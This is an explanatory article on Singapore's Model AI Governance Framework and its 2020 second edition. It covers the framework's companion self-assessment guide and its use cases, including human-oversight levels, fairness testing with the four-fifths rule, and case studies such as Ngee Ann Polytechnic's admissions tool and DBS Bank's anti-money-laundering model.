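# Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework: the second edition of 2020 and its companion guides

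## What did Singapore publish in January 2020, and what had changed since 2019?

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework is a set of voluntary guidelines for organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) in their products, services or internal decisions. The guidelines cover how to assign responsibility for AI systems, keep people involved in decisions, handle data and models, and deal with customers and other outsiders. The Info-communications Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates the digital and media industries, publishes the framework with the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which administers the country's privacy law. The two are legally the same body because the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 designates IMDA as the PDPC.

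The first edition appeared in January 2019. PDPC's *Second Edition of Model AI Governance Framework Now Available* (2020) announced the second on 21 January 2020, together with two companion documents. One is the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations (ISAGO), a list of questions for comparing an organisation's practices with the framework. The other is a Compendium of Use Cases, which describes how named organisations applied the framework or aligned with it.

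### Origins

The guidelines began as a discussion paper. IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018) announced three linked projects on 5 June 2018: an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data under a former Attorney-General, V.K. Rajah; a five-year research programme at Singapore Management University; and a paper from PDPC to frame the Council's deliberations. From the start, the government wanted guidance that industry would adopt voluntarily. PDPC's *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (2018) argued that governance should be "light-touch" because prescriptive rules imposed too early could hinder or distort the technology. The paper already contained both of the later framework's principles, a grid for weighing the probability of harm against its severity, and the exclusion of legal liability.

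IMDA (2019) released the first edition for public consultation and pilot adoption on 23 January 2019, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. PDPC's *A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Public Consultation* (2019) invited comments until 30 June. IMDA also promised to work with the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution on a "measurement matrix" that regulators and certification bodies could use to judge whether organisations deploy AI responsibly. A year later, according to IMDA's *Singapore and World Economic Forum driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020), the collaboration had produced ISAGO, a tool organisations use to assess themselves.

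### Status, scope and principles

The framework is voluntary. The second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), states that adopting it does not excuse an organisation from complying with existing laws, and that firms in finance, healthcare and law may also be subject to their own sector's rules.

PDPC calls the framework "accountability-based" because it relies on organisations being able to show what they did and why, not on fixed rules about outcomes. A firm that adopts the framework and keeps good records can use them to demonstrate responsible data practices, for example under the Personal Data Protection Act. The legal blog Data Protection Report gave this as the reason companies should apply the framework even though it is not binding. The benefit is modest, since PDPC does not promise a lighter penalty or a presumption of compliance in return.

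PDPC describes the framework as neutral between algorithms, technologies and sectors, and in 2020 added company size and business model to that list. But the framework is for organisations that deploy AI "at scale", and PDPC excludes those that only use off-the-shelf software updated to include AI. The advice applies mainly to machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data, and less to pure decision trees. The framework does not cover legal liability, intellectual property, wider social effects such as those on employment and competition, or catastrophic failure after a cyber-attack on an organisation that depends heavily on AI.

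The first of the two principles is that organisations using AI in decision-making should ensure that the process is explainable, transparent and fair. The second is that AI should be human-centric, meaning that people's interests, including their well-being and safety, are the primary considerations in its design, development and deployment. PDPC concedes that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are impossible and asks organisations to come as close as they can. The practical advice falls into four areas:

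- internal governance structures and measures
- determining the level of human involvement in AI-augmented decision-making
- operations management
- stakeholder interaction and communication

### The two editions side by side

PDPC opens the second edition of its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* with a summary of changes. A comparison with the 2019 text shows that the summary describes the additions correctly. But it lists as clarifications two points already in the first edition, and it omits the most pervasive change.

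The biggest additions are in operations management. In 2019 PDPC named three ways to make algorithms more transparent: explainability, repeatability (the same result in the same scenario) and traceability (documented decision-making). The second edition adds robustness (the ability to cope with faulty or unexpected input), reproducibility (whether an independent team can get the same results from the organisation's documentation) and auditability (whether a system is ready for an assessment of its algorithms, data and design). A firm that adopts these has new work, such as deliberately testing a model with faulty or unexpected input or preparing documentation that lets outsiders replicate its development.

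However, PDPC also asked firms to choose among the measures. A firm should first identify the features with the greatest impact on stakeholders, and then the measures that would do most to build their trust. Explainability, robustness and regular tuning are nearly standard, while reproducibility, auditability and traceability require more resources and may suit only particular features or scenarios. Traceability, one of the three main measures in 2019, therefore has a lower priority in the second edition.

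The advice on human involvement kept its three levels and its grid but changed how a firm uses them. In 2019 a firm chose its level of oversight from the grid alone, by rating the probability and severity of harm. In 2020 PDPC called these "two of the more important factors" and added the nature of the harm, its reversibility, and whether human involvement is feasible at all. PDPC's examples of where it may not be feasible are high-speed trading and driverless vehicles, because a person could not approve each decision. A firm can now cite feasibility as a reason for less oversight even where the possible harm is serious.

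The second edition also expanded the definition of the middle level, human-over-the-loop. In PDPC's first edition, it meant only that a person could adjust parameters while the algorithm ran. It now means that a person supervises the system and can take over when it meets unexpected or undesirable events. The official summary lists this as a clarification, but I doubt every firm will see it as so minor, because staff who could alter the settings but did not watch the system would have met the old definition but not the new one.

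The worked example, a driver choosing among the routes a GPS navigator offers, stayed the same and fits the new definition poorly.

One of the two new titles, "Determining the level of human involvement in AI-augmented decision-making", is only a better label for what was called "Determining AI Decision-Making Model". The other change, from "Customer Relationship Management" to "Stakeholder interaction and communication", added new tasks. PDPC now separates consumers from boards, employees, regulators and business partners, and covers each stage for the consumer, from first considering a product to contesting a decision. It also lists six kinds of information that a firm may need from its AI supplier, including the source of the training data and the safeguards against bias. The 2019 advice on suppliers was little more than to ask them for help with explanations.

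Other entries in the summary change little for firms. PDPC marks the annexed list of ethical principles as reference only and notes that the framework does not address them all, but the 2019 glossary included the same caveat. The note that training data may be personal or non-personal is a clarification. The Compendium and short illustrations from eight companies in the main text replaced the 2019 annex, which had a single use case, a hospital-bill estimator from the company UCARE.AI. These give firms more examples to follow but add no recommendations.

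Algorithm audits, which seek to discover how the algorithms in a model actually operate, were not new either. According to the summary, an audit should take place only when necessary and only at a regulator's request, a condition PDPC had already set in 2019. The second edition adds that the request forms part of a forensic investigation, and that audits should normally wait until they are expected to clearly benefit one. PDPC had narrowed the role of audits more sharply before the first edition. In the discussion paper, it had treated them as an option for an organisation's own risk management and thought that good ones could foster consumer trust. The annex is also in some tension with the new measure of auditability, under which PDPC welcomes evaluation by internal or external auditors as a contribution to trustworthiness.

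The summary omits the change in tone. In 2019 PDPC wrote that organisations "should" have internal governance structures, implement a sound risk management system, disclose whether their products use AI, and open channels for feedback. In the second edition it writes that such structures "help to ensure" oversight, that firms "can consider" the risk controls, and that they "are encouraged" to make the disclosures and open the channels. PDPC also changed its advice on ensuring that a person can take control of safety-critical systems, from something organisations should do to something that "would be prudent". Some firm language remains, notably in the two principles and in the advice to allocate responsibility for AI to appropriate staff.

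The framework was voluntary in both years, so the softer wording removed no legal duty, but it matters to anyone assessing a company against the text. A company without risk controls for its AI fell short of the 2019 edition, but under the 2020 edition it can say that it considered them and decided against them.

### What the Working Group asked for

Four days before the consultation closed, volunteers from two non-profits, DataKind SG and Effective Altruism SG, worked with AI researchers, data scientists and academics to send PDPC a detailed reply. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI's *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019) supports the idea of baseline guidance but argues that the first edition takes too narrow a view of AI and says too little about harm. The second edition fully adopted few of the response's main requests.

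| Request, June 2019 | Second edition, January 2020 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Cover AI other than machine learning, and AI that generates content | Broader definition of AI outputs; advice still mainly for machine learning | Mostly not |
| Guide users of off-the-shelf AI | Exclusion unchanged; new advice on obtaining information from suppliers | In part |
| Explain the guiding principles in depth, with examples | Wording almost identical to 2019 | No |
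| Discuss harms at length, including stereotyping and under-representation | Introductory passage on risks unchanged | No |
| Consult diverse communities and promote diversity in hiring | More varied list of respondents; no advice on hiring | Mostly not |
| Let employees report misuse confidentially, without reprisal | No such advice | No |
| Let consumers challenge AI decisions and other outputs | A channel to contest certain categories of decision | In part |
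| Name events that should trigger an algorithm audit | No triggers | No |
| Rename the decision-making section "Assessing Risk and Calibrating Human Oversight" | New title on human involvement, still limited to decisions | In part |
| Replace the thin use case with a more detailed one | Annex removed; separate Compendium | In form |

The second edition's lack of explanation of the principles is the hardest gap to account for, because PDPC's 2018 paper had already explained each term separately and linked human-centric design to avoiding foreseeable harm. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI proposed testing the shorter version by asking what a well-intentioned company might build that is *not* human-centric. If that question has no easy answer, the term is too vague to govern anything. The second edition does not make it any easier for a firm to answer.

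The group made a similar criticism of the UCARE.AI case study, which credited automation with reducing human bias. The group replied that the same could be said of almost any automated predictor, even one that reproduces discrimination from its training data. It also rejected the suggestion that a human-centric design could justify leaving people out of the loop, since whether a system benefits people is a separate question from how much they oversee it.

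One of the smaller objections closely matches a change in the second edition. In 2019 PDPC reasoned that if a person reviewed an AI-assisted decision before confirming it, the decision was no different from one made without AI and had already had its human review. The Working Group answered that the AI may shape the options the person sees, and that people grow complacent when a machine assists them. The second edition leaves out PDPC's 2019 passage. PDPC attributes the revision to the experience of organisations that had adopted AI and to its exchanges with expert groups at the European Commission and the OECD, and does not say which comment led to which change, so the omission does not prove that the Working Group influenced it.

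The Working Group had also complained that the 2019 acknowledgements named only corporations and trade organisations. In the second edition, PDPC thanks 38 contributors, up from 19 in the first. They include the Working Group and LawTech.Asia, which had submitted a version of the framework tailored to legal technology. Most of the others are companies, including Apple, Google, several banks and all eight firms whose practices illustrate the main text. No consumer association or trade union is named. The list suggests whose feedback PDPC valued, but not how much influence each organisation had or whether it follows or endorses the framework. Consumers may still have had a voice, since IMDA had planned from the outset to include representatives of their interests on the Advisory Council.

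## What does the framework ask a firm to do?

PDPC arranges the four areas roughly in the order a firm would meet them. The firm can adapt the advice and leave out whatever is not relevant. PDPC also suggests looking at alternatives to AI where the cost of using it ethically outweighs the expected benefits.

### Internal governance

A firm can manage the risks of AI through its existing risk management and take ethical questions to an ethics review board or something similar, so it does not need a new department. But the appropriate staff should know which stages they are responsible for, including assessing possible harm to individuals, monitoring the deployed model and reviewing how the firm handles feedback. PDPC calls the support and participation of top management and the board "crucial". It also suggests a coordinating body with members from across the organisation, if necessary and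 possible.

Training depends on the job. Staff who work directly with a model may need to learn how to interpret its output and detect bias in its data. A salesperson who uses an AI tool to make recommendations needs only to understand its benefits, risks and limitations well enough to know when to alert an expert.

The risk controls are mostly ordinary management applied to AI. A firm checks that its training data are adequate for the purpose, reports problems with the deployed system to the right level of management, and makes sure that knowledge is not lost when key staff leave. Since people cannot watch every output of a large system, PDPC also suggests automated monitoring, for example a model that outputs a confidence score with each prediction.

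The payments company Mastercard, for example, reviews riskier AI projects more closely. It gives each proposed project an initial risk score, based on factors that include the types and sources of data, the effect on individuals and the project's fit with corporate initiatives. It also looks for ways to reduce the risk from the data or from possible bias. Low-risk projects go straight to model development, while high-risk projects go to a Governance Council, whose members include the chief data, privacy and information security officers, data scientists and representatives of business teams.

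This keeps senior staff from reviewing every minor project, but if the initial score wrongly rates a project as low-risk, the people best placed to notice the mistake will not review it. PDPC does not report where Mastercard draws the line or how many projects fall on each side, so another firm can copy the structure but not the threshold.

### Human involvement

Before choosing a level of oversight, a firm should state its commercial objective and weigh it against the risks, guided by its corporate values. PDPC also asks firms to consider differences between countries and risks that appear only at group level. If many investors follow the same stock recommendation algorithm, for example, their similar trades could make the whole market more volatile. The firm then chooses among three levels of human involvement:

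- Human-in-the-loop: the AI only recommends, and no decision takes effect until a person acts. A doctor may use AI to identify possible diagnoses but makes the final decision, so the system has to provide enough information for an informed choice.
- Human-over-the-loop: the AI decides while a person supervises and can take over. Computer Weekly reported that DBS Bank chose this approach for its anti-money-laundering model.
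- Human-out-of-the-loop: the AI decides with no human oversight of individual decisions and no override. An airline might let a model forecast demand and a second program optimise the flight schedule from the forecast.

One product can use more than one level of human involvement. Suade Labs, which sells software for regulatory reporting, keeps a human in the loop for the software's results because interpreting them takes expertise and mistakes could be costly for its clients. It uses human-over-the-loop for tuning the model, so that clients can choose whether they prefer false alarms or missed cases.

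*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects to PDPC's statement that an out-of-the-loop system has "full control", on the grounds that AI never has control in the human, deliberative sense. The phrase is loose, but a firm has to settle whether anyone can override the system, and the definition is clear about that.

To help with the choice, PDPC offers a two-by-two grid, the probability-severity matrix, on which the firm rates how likely a decision is to harm an individual or organisation and how serious the harm would be. PDPC's example is an online shop that wants to automate its food recommendations. The harm is a recommendation that does not meet the customer's perceived needs. Severity is low because customers still decide what to buy, while probability may be high or low depending on how well the system works. PDPC concludes that no human needs to be involved, though the shop should review that choice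 regularly.

| | Low probability of harm | High probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| High severity | No level given | No level given |
| Low severity | Human-out-of-the-loop in the shop example | Human-out-of-the-loop in the shop example |

The example is too easy to test the method, because probability makes no difference to the answer. PDPC itself calls it a simple illustration. The grid gives no default level of human oversight for a firm with a rare but disastrous risk, or for one whose system often causes serious harm. Most readers would infer that the second firm needs a human in the loop, but the grid does not specify this.

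The answer also depends on what the firm counts as harm. The shop counts only unsuitable recommendations. If it also considered the effect of repeatedly promoting alcohol to a customer who was trying to stop drinking, it might rate the severity much higher and choose another level.

Grab, the Singapore-based ride-hailing company, is a more realistic case. Its model makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute, considering drivers' preferred trips and locations. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each allocation, Grab would need more than 800 reviewers working at any moment. Grab also judged that a poor match often does little or no harm to life, and it chose human-out-of-the-loop with continuous review of the model.

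That seems reasonable for individual trips. The number of allocations rules out having a person approve each one, but it does not rule out having a person supervise the system and take over when it fails, which would be human-over-the-loop. Grab's focus on harm to life also leaves out drivers' earnings, which could suffer if the model consistently gave some drivers worse trips. PDPC asks firms to look for this kind of group-level risk, which reviewing a single trip would not reveal.

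Feasibility is the most troubling factor because it can count against human review where the stakes are high, as with driverless vehicles. A firm could equally conclude that it should not automate a decision that is too fast for a person to check and too dangerous to get wrong. PDPC does not draw that conclusion or say which factor should take priority.

PDPC defends this approach on the grounds that context varies by sector, because a hospital considering a wrong diagnosis and a clothing shop considering a wrong recommendation cannot use the same definition of harm. For safety-critical systems, it adds that a person should be able to take control or, where that is not possible, to shut the system down safely. The variation between sectors is a good reason not to define harm centrally, but it does not explain why PDPC could not suggest a default level for each cell and let firms depart from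 it with reasons. The advice on safety-critical systems also does not obviously help someone whose application for a loan or a job is rejected by an algorithm.

Another objection is that firms may be unable to fill in the grid. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) argues that some AI technologies are so uncertain that nobody can calculate the probability or impact of harm. Fry is criticising risk-based governance in general, and the argument hardly applies to Grab, which can learn from millions of past trips. But PDPC's grid has no cell for "unknown", so the objection matters more for a firm with a new kind of system.

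Choosing human-in-the-loop does not guarantee meaningful oversight either. PDPC describes the person as having full control, but a doctor who accepted every suggestion without thinking would still meet the definition. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI warned of such complacency in 2019. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, now calls it automation bias, which *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* defines as over-trusting an automated system that has been reliable in the past.

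The newer guidance for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks over several steps, is more specific on both points. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that firms regularly audit human oversight, monitor how often people override the system and how quickly they respond, and define checkpoints that need human approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the four triggers for these checkpoints: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries that the user sets.

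### Data and models

The third area, operations management, starts with data. PDPC asks firms to understand data lineage, meaning where their data came from, how the data moved and changed within the firm, and how the firm keeps them accurate. A firm can trace lineage backward from a result to its source, forward from the source to its use, or both. A record of this lineage helps the firm find the cause of an error. If a supplier has mixed data from several sources and their origin is unclear, the firm should assess the risk of using them.

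Data quality covers more than accuracy, since an accurate dataset may still be incomplete, out of date or irrelevant to the new purpose. Joining several datasets can introduce errors. PDPC also asks whether people have filtered, labelled or edited the data, because their judgements become part of what the model learns. Suade Labs has as many people as practicable label its text so that no one person's reading has too much influence.

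The framework highlights two kinds of bias. Selection bias occurs when the data do not represent the conditions in which the model will work. For example, training data with only Asian faces are unsuitable for a facial recognition system that will be used on a population that includes other groups. Measurement bias comes from the device that collects the data, such as a camera with its colour filter turned off.

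More varied and complete data can reduce bias. PDPC also warns against removing attributes too early. A firm that deletes data on race or sex, for example, may no longer be able to check whether its model treats those groups differently.

PDPC asks firms to use different datasets to train, test and validate a model, so that they do not judge it on examples used to train it. Where a dataset is too small to split, PDPC asks for other safeguards against systematic bias. If a firm updates a dataset with data that the model has already processed, retraining the model on it can reinforce the original bias.

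PDPC then describes seven measures for making algorithms more transparent:

| Measure | What the firm should be able to do | Example | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Explain how the model works or how its predictions enter into decisions | Document why staff chose the model | Essential |
| Repeatability | Get the same result in the same scenario | Test consistency in live use | Essential where a model is hard to explain |
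| Robustness | Keep the system working despite errors and faulty input | Test it with foreseeable wrong input | Essential |
| Regular tuning | Keep the model suited to changing behaviour | Update it with new data | Essential |
| Traceability | Show which data and processes led to a decision | Keep an audit trail | Costly extra |
| Reproducibility | Let an independent team get the same results from its documentation | Provide files that replicate each development step | Costly extra |
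| Auditability | Have the system ready for an assessment of its algorithms, data and design | Keep a central log of data sources and processing | Costly extra |

PDPC accepts that even the essential measures may not be feasible or cost-effective for every algorithm. Within robustness, it reserves adversarial testing, which deliberately tries to make a model fail, for selected features. The essential and additional measures also overlap. Documenting how staff trained and selected a model counts as explainability, but it is also half of traceability, so a firm that carries out the essential measures thoroughly has already done part of an additional one.

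Repeatability is a weak substitute for an explanation because a model can make the same unfair decision every time. PDPC acknowledges that the two are not equivalent, and recommends counterfactual fairness testing, which checks whether a decision would stay the same if a sensitive attribute such as race or gender were different. A test that changes only the recorded race can miss unfairness, because a model that never uses that field will give the same result even if other data it uses act as a proxy for race.

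Testing should also reflect the conditions in which the system will work. PDPC's example is a warehouse robot that has to avoid people. If everyone in the tests wears a white lab coat, the robot may learn to avoid lab coats and fail to recognise a worker in a coloured shirt.

### The four-fifths rule

The framework's only numerical test of fairness comes from the hiring company pymetrics. The best employees at a client company play games that measure traits such as attention and recall, and pymetrics uses the results to build a profile for the job. Applicants play the same games, and a model assesses how well they fit the profile. PDPC reports that pymetrics deploys a model only if it passes the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines.

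Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the model selects 50 of the men, a selection rate of 50%. Four-fifths of 50% is 40%, so the model must select at least 40 women to pass. With 39, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be 0.78 and the model would fail.

PDPC says the comparison is with the majority group. The US rule, as given in *Information on impact* (2010) from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), uses the group with the highest selection rate. The difference matters when a minority group has the highest rate. Suppose men are the majority and the model selects 35% of men and 50% of women. Under PDPC's version, women are compared with men and easily pass. Under the US rule, men are compared with women and fail, because 35 divided by 50 is 0.7. As PDPC describes it, pymetrics' own calculation compares the highest-passing group with the lowest, which matches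 the US rule.

Passing the four-fifths rule does not prove that a selection process is lawful. Under the US text, differences small enough to pass can still count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if the numbers are small. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) criticises computer scientists for turning one part of discrimination law into a general measure of fairness. Passing also does not show that the selection process predicts good performance at work, since a lottery would usually pass with enough applicants.

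The result also depends on which applicants the firm counts together. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics' models screened between December 2018 and December 2022. Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But 10.62% of positions, examined separately, showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

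For example, if a company recommends only men for one job and only women for another, the totals for men and women can match even though each job excludes one sex. US guidelines apply the test to each job, so the position-level result is more relevant. That result may even be too low, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race and the researchers left out positions with too little data. Fortune (2026) reported that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

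These results are consistent with pymetrics having run its test before deployment. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, including company staff, published a case study of the screening tool, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. According to the web page *Algorithm Audits*, the 2020 audit mainly checked whether the company's code faithfully implemented the rule. Bommasani and colleagues note that the auditors inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. A company can therefore apply the test correctly before deployment and still have models that fail it with real applicants. PDPC's account includes testing after deployment, and the later findings suggest that this is at least as important as testing beforehand.

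Even a perfect record for every position would not reveal whether the same applicants are being turned down everywhere. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any, which is more than chance would predict. The four-fifths rule cannot detect this pattern because it compares groups.

The rule's status in the United States is now uncertain. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review noted that rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. PDPC presents the rule as one company's practice and does not recommend it to everyone, so a firm in Singapore would in any case need to choose a standard and the groups to compare.

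### Communication

The last area covers what a firm tells people and what they can do about a decision. PDPC encourages firms to disclose whether their products or services use AI and, where appropriate, how it contributes to decisions. A firm can also say how a decision may affect the customer and whether it can be reversed. For example, a lender might explain that a poor credit rating could lead to refusals elsewhere, and that more evidence of creditworthiness could change the decision.

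PDPC suggests that firms apply the same standard of disclosure to AI decisions as to human ones. It recognises that a technical account may not help most customers. A counterfactual explanation may be more useful: "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". This gives the applicant something to act on, but it does not show that the lender was right to give debt so much weight. PDPC accepts that firms may withhold information if disclosing it would help criminals avoid fraud or money-laundering checks, or would expose confidential business information.

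Firms do not have to let customers opt out of AI. PDPC lists six factors to consider:

- the degree of risk or harm to the individual
- whether the decision is reversible
- whether another way of making the decision is available
- the cost or trade-offs of the alternative
- the complexity and inefficiency of running parallel systems
- technical feasibility

Only the first two factors are mainly about the customer, while the others largely concern what is practical for the firm. PDPC does not weight the factors, so a firm could refuse an opt-out for a high-risk decision by citing the cost of a second system. If a firm does not offer an opt-out, PDPC considers it prudent to offer another form of recourse, such as a channel for reviewing the decision.

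PDPC says it would be reasonable to have a person review a fully automated decision that may have a material effect on a consumer. This partly solves the feasibility problem, because a firm that cannot check thousands of decisions a minute may still be able to check the few that customers contest. However, PDPC does not define "material", and a later review cannot undo harm such as a car crash. Human review also depends on disclosure, because customers are unlikely to request one if they do not know that an algorithm made the decision.

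Firms also need to plan how a chatbot hands a user over to a person. The pharmaceutical company MSD tells employees that its IT help chatbot, Jennie, is AI-powered. If Jennie fails to give a satisfactory answer in three attempts, it forwards the request and the chat log to a member of staff, so the employee does not have to start again.

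## How do firms check themselves against the framework, and what do the published cases show?

A firm can compare its practices with this advice by working through ISAGO, the self-assessment guide. Its full text, the World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), has 64 questions: three on the firm's objectives in using AI, nine on internal governance, four on human involvement, 32 on operations management and 16 on communication. Most questions come with a list of practices the firm could adopt, though some share a list.

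Some of these practices are more specific than anything in the framework. For example, a firm can check whether a model is out of date by training a "challenger" model on newer data and running it alongside the live one. If the challenger consistently does better, the patterns in the data have probably changed. The World Economic Forum and its Singapore partners suggest human-in-the-loop for pricing million-dollar commodity bids and human-out-of-the-loop for an airline's spare-parts forecasts, where a model makes thousands or millions of small decisions.

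The self-assessment guide also advises firms not to attempt every practice, since some will not apply. It labels thirteen questions "Relevant only in limited scenarios" to help firms set priorities. Several of these cover measures that the framework treats as resource-intensive extras, such as reproducibility. But the label also applies to question 4.16, on selection bias, which is hard to justify because selection bias can affect any machine learning model.

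ISAGO sets no score or pass mark, and nobody outside the firm has to check the answers. Some questions are easy to answer yes. Question 1.2 covers only whether the firm "considered conducting" a cost-benefit assessment. Question 3.2 covers whether it implemented the "appropriate" level of human involvement, but the firm decides what is appropriate. ISAGO can help a conscientious firm find gaps, but two firms with identical answers may have very different practices. Singapore later responded to the lack of testing with AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems.

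IMDA says that over 60 organisations contributed to ISAGO, and the acknowledgements name 44, including several companies whose practices PDPC then published as examples, such as DBS Bank, Visa and the identity-checking company Callsign. The factors suggested under question 3.2 for choosing a level of human involvement include risk appetite, customer experience and operating cost. Callsign's published case uses the same three factors, and in its example of a bank checking users' identities, each is a reason for less human involvement. For instance, the bank might intervene less in corporate payments because wrongly stopping one could have serious consequences. That concern is legitimate, but the example shows that a firm can use the severity of harm to argue for less oversight, depending on which harm it chooses to consider.

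### Sixteen cases and a count of fifteen

The first volume of PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases*, in January 2020, described eight organisations. The second, in October 2020, added the City of Darwin in Australia, Google, Microsoft, the Singapore software company TAIGER, and four companies that had worked with AI Singapore, a national AI programme.

| Organisation | Use of AI | Human involvement | Main result reported |
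|---|---|---|---|
| Callsign | Checking users' identities | Over the loop in development; clients help choose the level in use | No figure |
| DBS Bank | Filtering money-laundering alerts | Over the loop | Staff time saved, no figure |
| HSBC | Scoring loan applicants | In the loop | No figure |
| MSD | Predicting which employees may leave | In the loop | No figure |
| Ngee Ann Polytechnic | Shortlisting applicants | Over the loop | 135 hours saved |
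| Omada Health | Suggesting messages for health coaches to send | In the loop | Higher use by coaches, no figure |
| UCARE.AI | Estimating hospital bills | Not stated | 82% average accuracy |
| Visa | Forecasting which cards customers will use for travel | Over the loop | No figure |
| City of Darwin | Analysing the movement of people and vehicles on CCTV | In the loop | Commercial break-ins down 38% |
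| Google | Recognising celebrities in video | Customers decide | Better performance across skin tones, no figure |
| Microsoft | Chatbots in general | Depends on the task | No figure |
| TAIGER | Extracting information from documents | In the loop at first, then over the loop | Some clients won from competitors |
| IBM | Rating the defect risk of product batches | In the loop at first, then over the loop | 85% on its prediction measure, against a target of 80% |
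| RenalTeam | Predicting which dialysis patients will need hospital care | In the loop | 36% better precision than nurses |
| Sompo | Flagging suspicious insurance claims | Over the loop | Accuracy up 12% after revisions |
| VersaFleet | Planning delivery routes | Users can override | Prototype only |

When the first volume of the Compendium came out, IMDA announced that fifteen global companies had "taken up" the framework. The number comes from IMDA's *List of organizations featured in the Model Framework*, which names eight organisations from the framework's illustrations and eight from the Compendium. MSD is in both, so the total is fifteen. The fifteen include Ngee Ann Polytechnic, which is a Singapore college rather than a global company.

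A footnote to the same announcement uses the more cautious phrase "takeup and alignment". An organisation can align with the framework without having changed anything in response to it. Microsoft announced its AI principles in 2016 and Google released its own in 2018, both before the first edition existed. HSBC built its controls on US banking guidance from 2011. The figure of fifteen therefore counts the organisations that PDPC featured and does not measure how many adopted the framework.

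PDPC's published cases do not fully support its statement that the organisations implemented or aligned with "all sections" of the framework. The UCARE.AI case does not specify a level of human involvement, and HSBC had not yet started telling customers when it used AI.

### An admissions tool, question by question

Ngee Ann Polytechnic's case has enough detail to test against ISAGO. Each year, the college lets students apply before they receive their final grades so that it can select them for aptitude and interest. Applicants write up to 600 characters about their suitability for the course and up to 1,000 about their talents and achievements. Most applicants are taking O-levels, the national secondary-school exams, while others come from the Institute of Technical Education (ITE), a vocational college.

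Staff used to spend 470 hours reading over 4,000 applications to three of the polytechnic's schools, or about seven minutes each. In July 2019 the polytechnic piloted EVA, a tool that reads the applications and selects people for interview. EVA finished in two hours, but staff saved only 135 hours, or 29%, because lecturers reread the applications it rejected.

PDPC published ISAGO six months after the pilot began, so the polytechnic could not have worked through the finished guide before launch. Six of the questions show how much PDPC's account reveals:

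| ISAGO question | What PDPC reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1: Did the organisation assess the impact on people? | It recognised a direct effect on students, especially those rejected | Any rating of probability or severity |
| 3.2: Did it implement the appropriate level of human involvement? | Human-over-the-loop, with lecturers rereading rejected applications | How many applicants the lecturers reinstated |
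| 4.17: Did it use different data for training, testing and validation? | Yes: O-level applicants for training, separate applications for testing and ITE applicants for validation | The size of each dataset |
| 4.18: Did it test the model on different demographic groups? | Validation on ITE applicants | Results by group, such as sex or ethnicity |
| 5.4: Did it tell people about the AI? | Yes: notices to applicants, an explanatory video and a media release | No obvious gap |
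| 5.16: Can people request a review? | Lecturers reread rejections automatically | Any way for an applicant to ask for a review |

In its answer to question 3.2, the polytechnic describes stronger oversight than its label implies. A rejection takes effect only after a lecturer has read the application, so rejected applicants have a human-in-the-loop safeguard. Applicants EVA selects go straight to interview, where a mistake wastes little more than the interviewer's time. However, the lecturers know that EVA has rejected every application they review, which could incline them to agree. The number of applicants they reinstated would help show whether their review makes a difference.

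PDPC gives EVA's accuracy as 76% but does not define a correct answer. The developers studied how staff had shortlisted candidates over the previous three years, so the figure probably measures agreement with past decisions. If so, even a tool with a perfect score could reproduce past unfairness. At 76%, EVA would get about 960 of 4,000 applications wrong. The figure also means little without a baseline. If staff had rejected 70% of past applicants, for example, a tool that rejected everyone would be 70% accurate.

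PDPC says that using both O-level and ITE applications minimised selection bias, but by its own account the training data came only from O-level students. Validating the model on ITE students is a useful test of whether it works for applicants outside its training data. But PDPC gives a single accuracy figure, so readers cannot tell whether EVA served ITE applicants as well as the others.

PDPC also reports that 92% of applicants were satisfied. The polytechnic invited these ratings at the end of an online chat with EVA, before the interviews, so they measure satisfaction with the chatbot more than the fairness of the selection. In its technical explanation, PDPC wrongly says that BERT, the language model behind EVA, uses recurrent and convolutional neural networks. BERT is a transformer, which is a different design.

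### Two banks, two kinds of oversight

DBS, Southeast Asia's largest bank by assets, uses AI to reduce the number of money-laundering alerts that staff have to review. An older system without AI flags transactions, and many of its alerts are false alarms. The AI model estimates how likely each alert is to be false. Staff skip the alerts it rates as very likely false, review the rest, and examine high-risk alerts in detail.

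DBS trained the model on about 8,000 alerts from one year. It then tested the model on about 4,500 alerts from a six-month period that it had kept out of the training data. Finally, it ran the old and new systems in parallel for four months, covering about 4,600 alerts. The whole process took almost two years. The bank now monitors the model monthly and reviews it every six months.

This is much more thorough than a single accuracy test, but PDPC does not report how many genuine cases the model missed at any stage. That is the most important number, because an alert the model wrongly dismisses with high confidence never reaches a person. PDPC mentions no random checks of dismissed alerts. An overall error rate would reveal little about DBS's methods, which the bank has good reason to keep secret.

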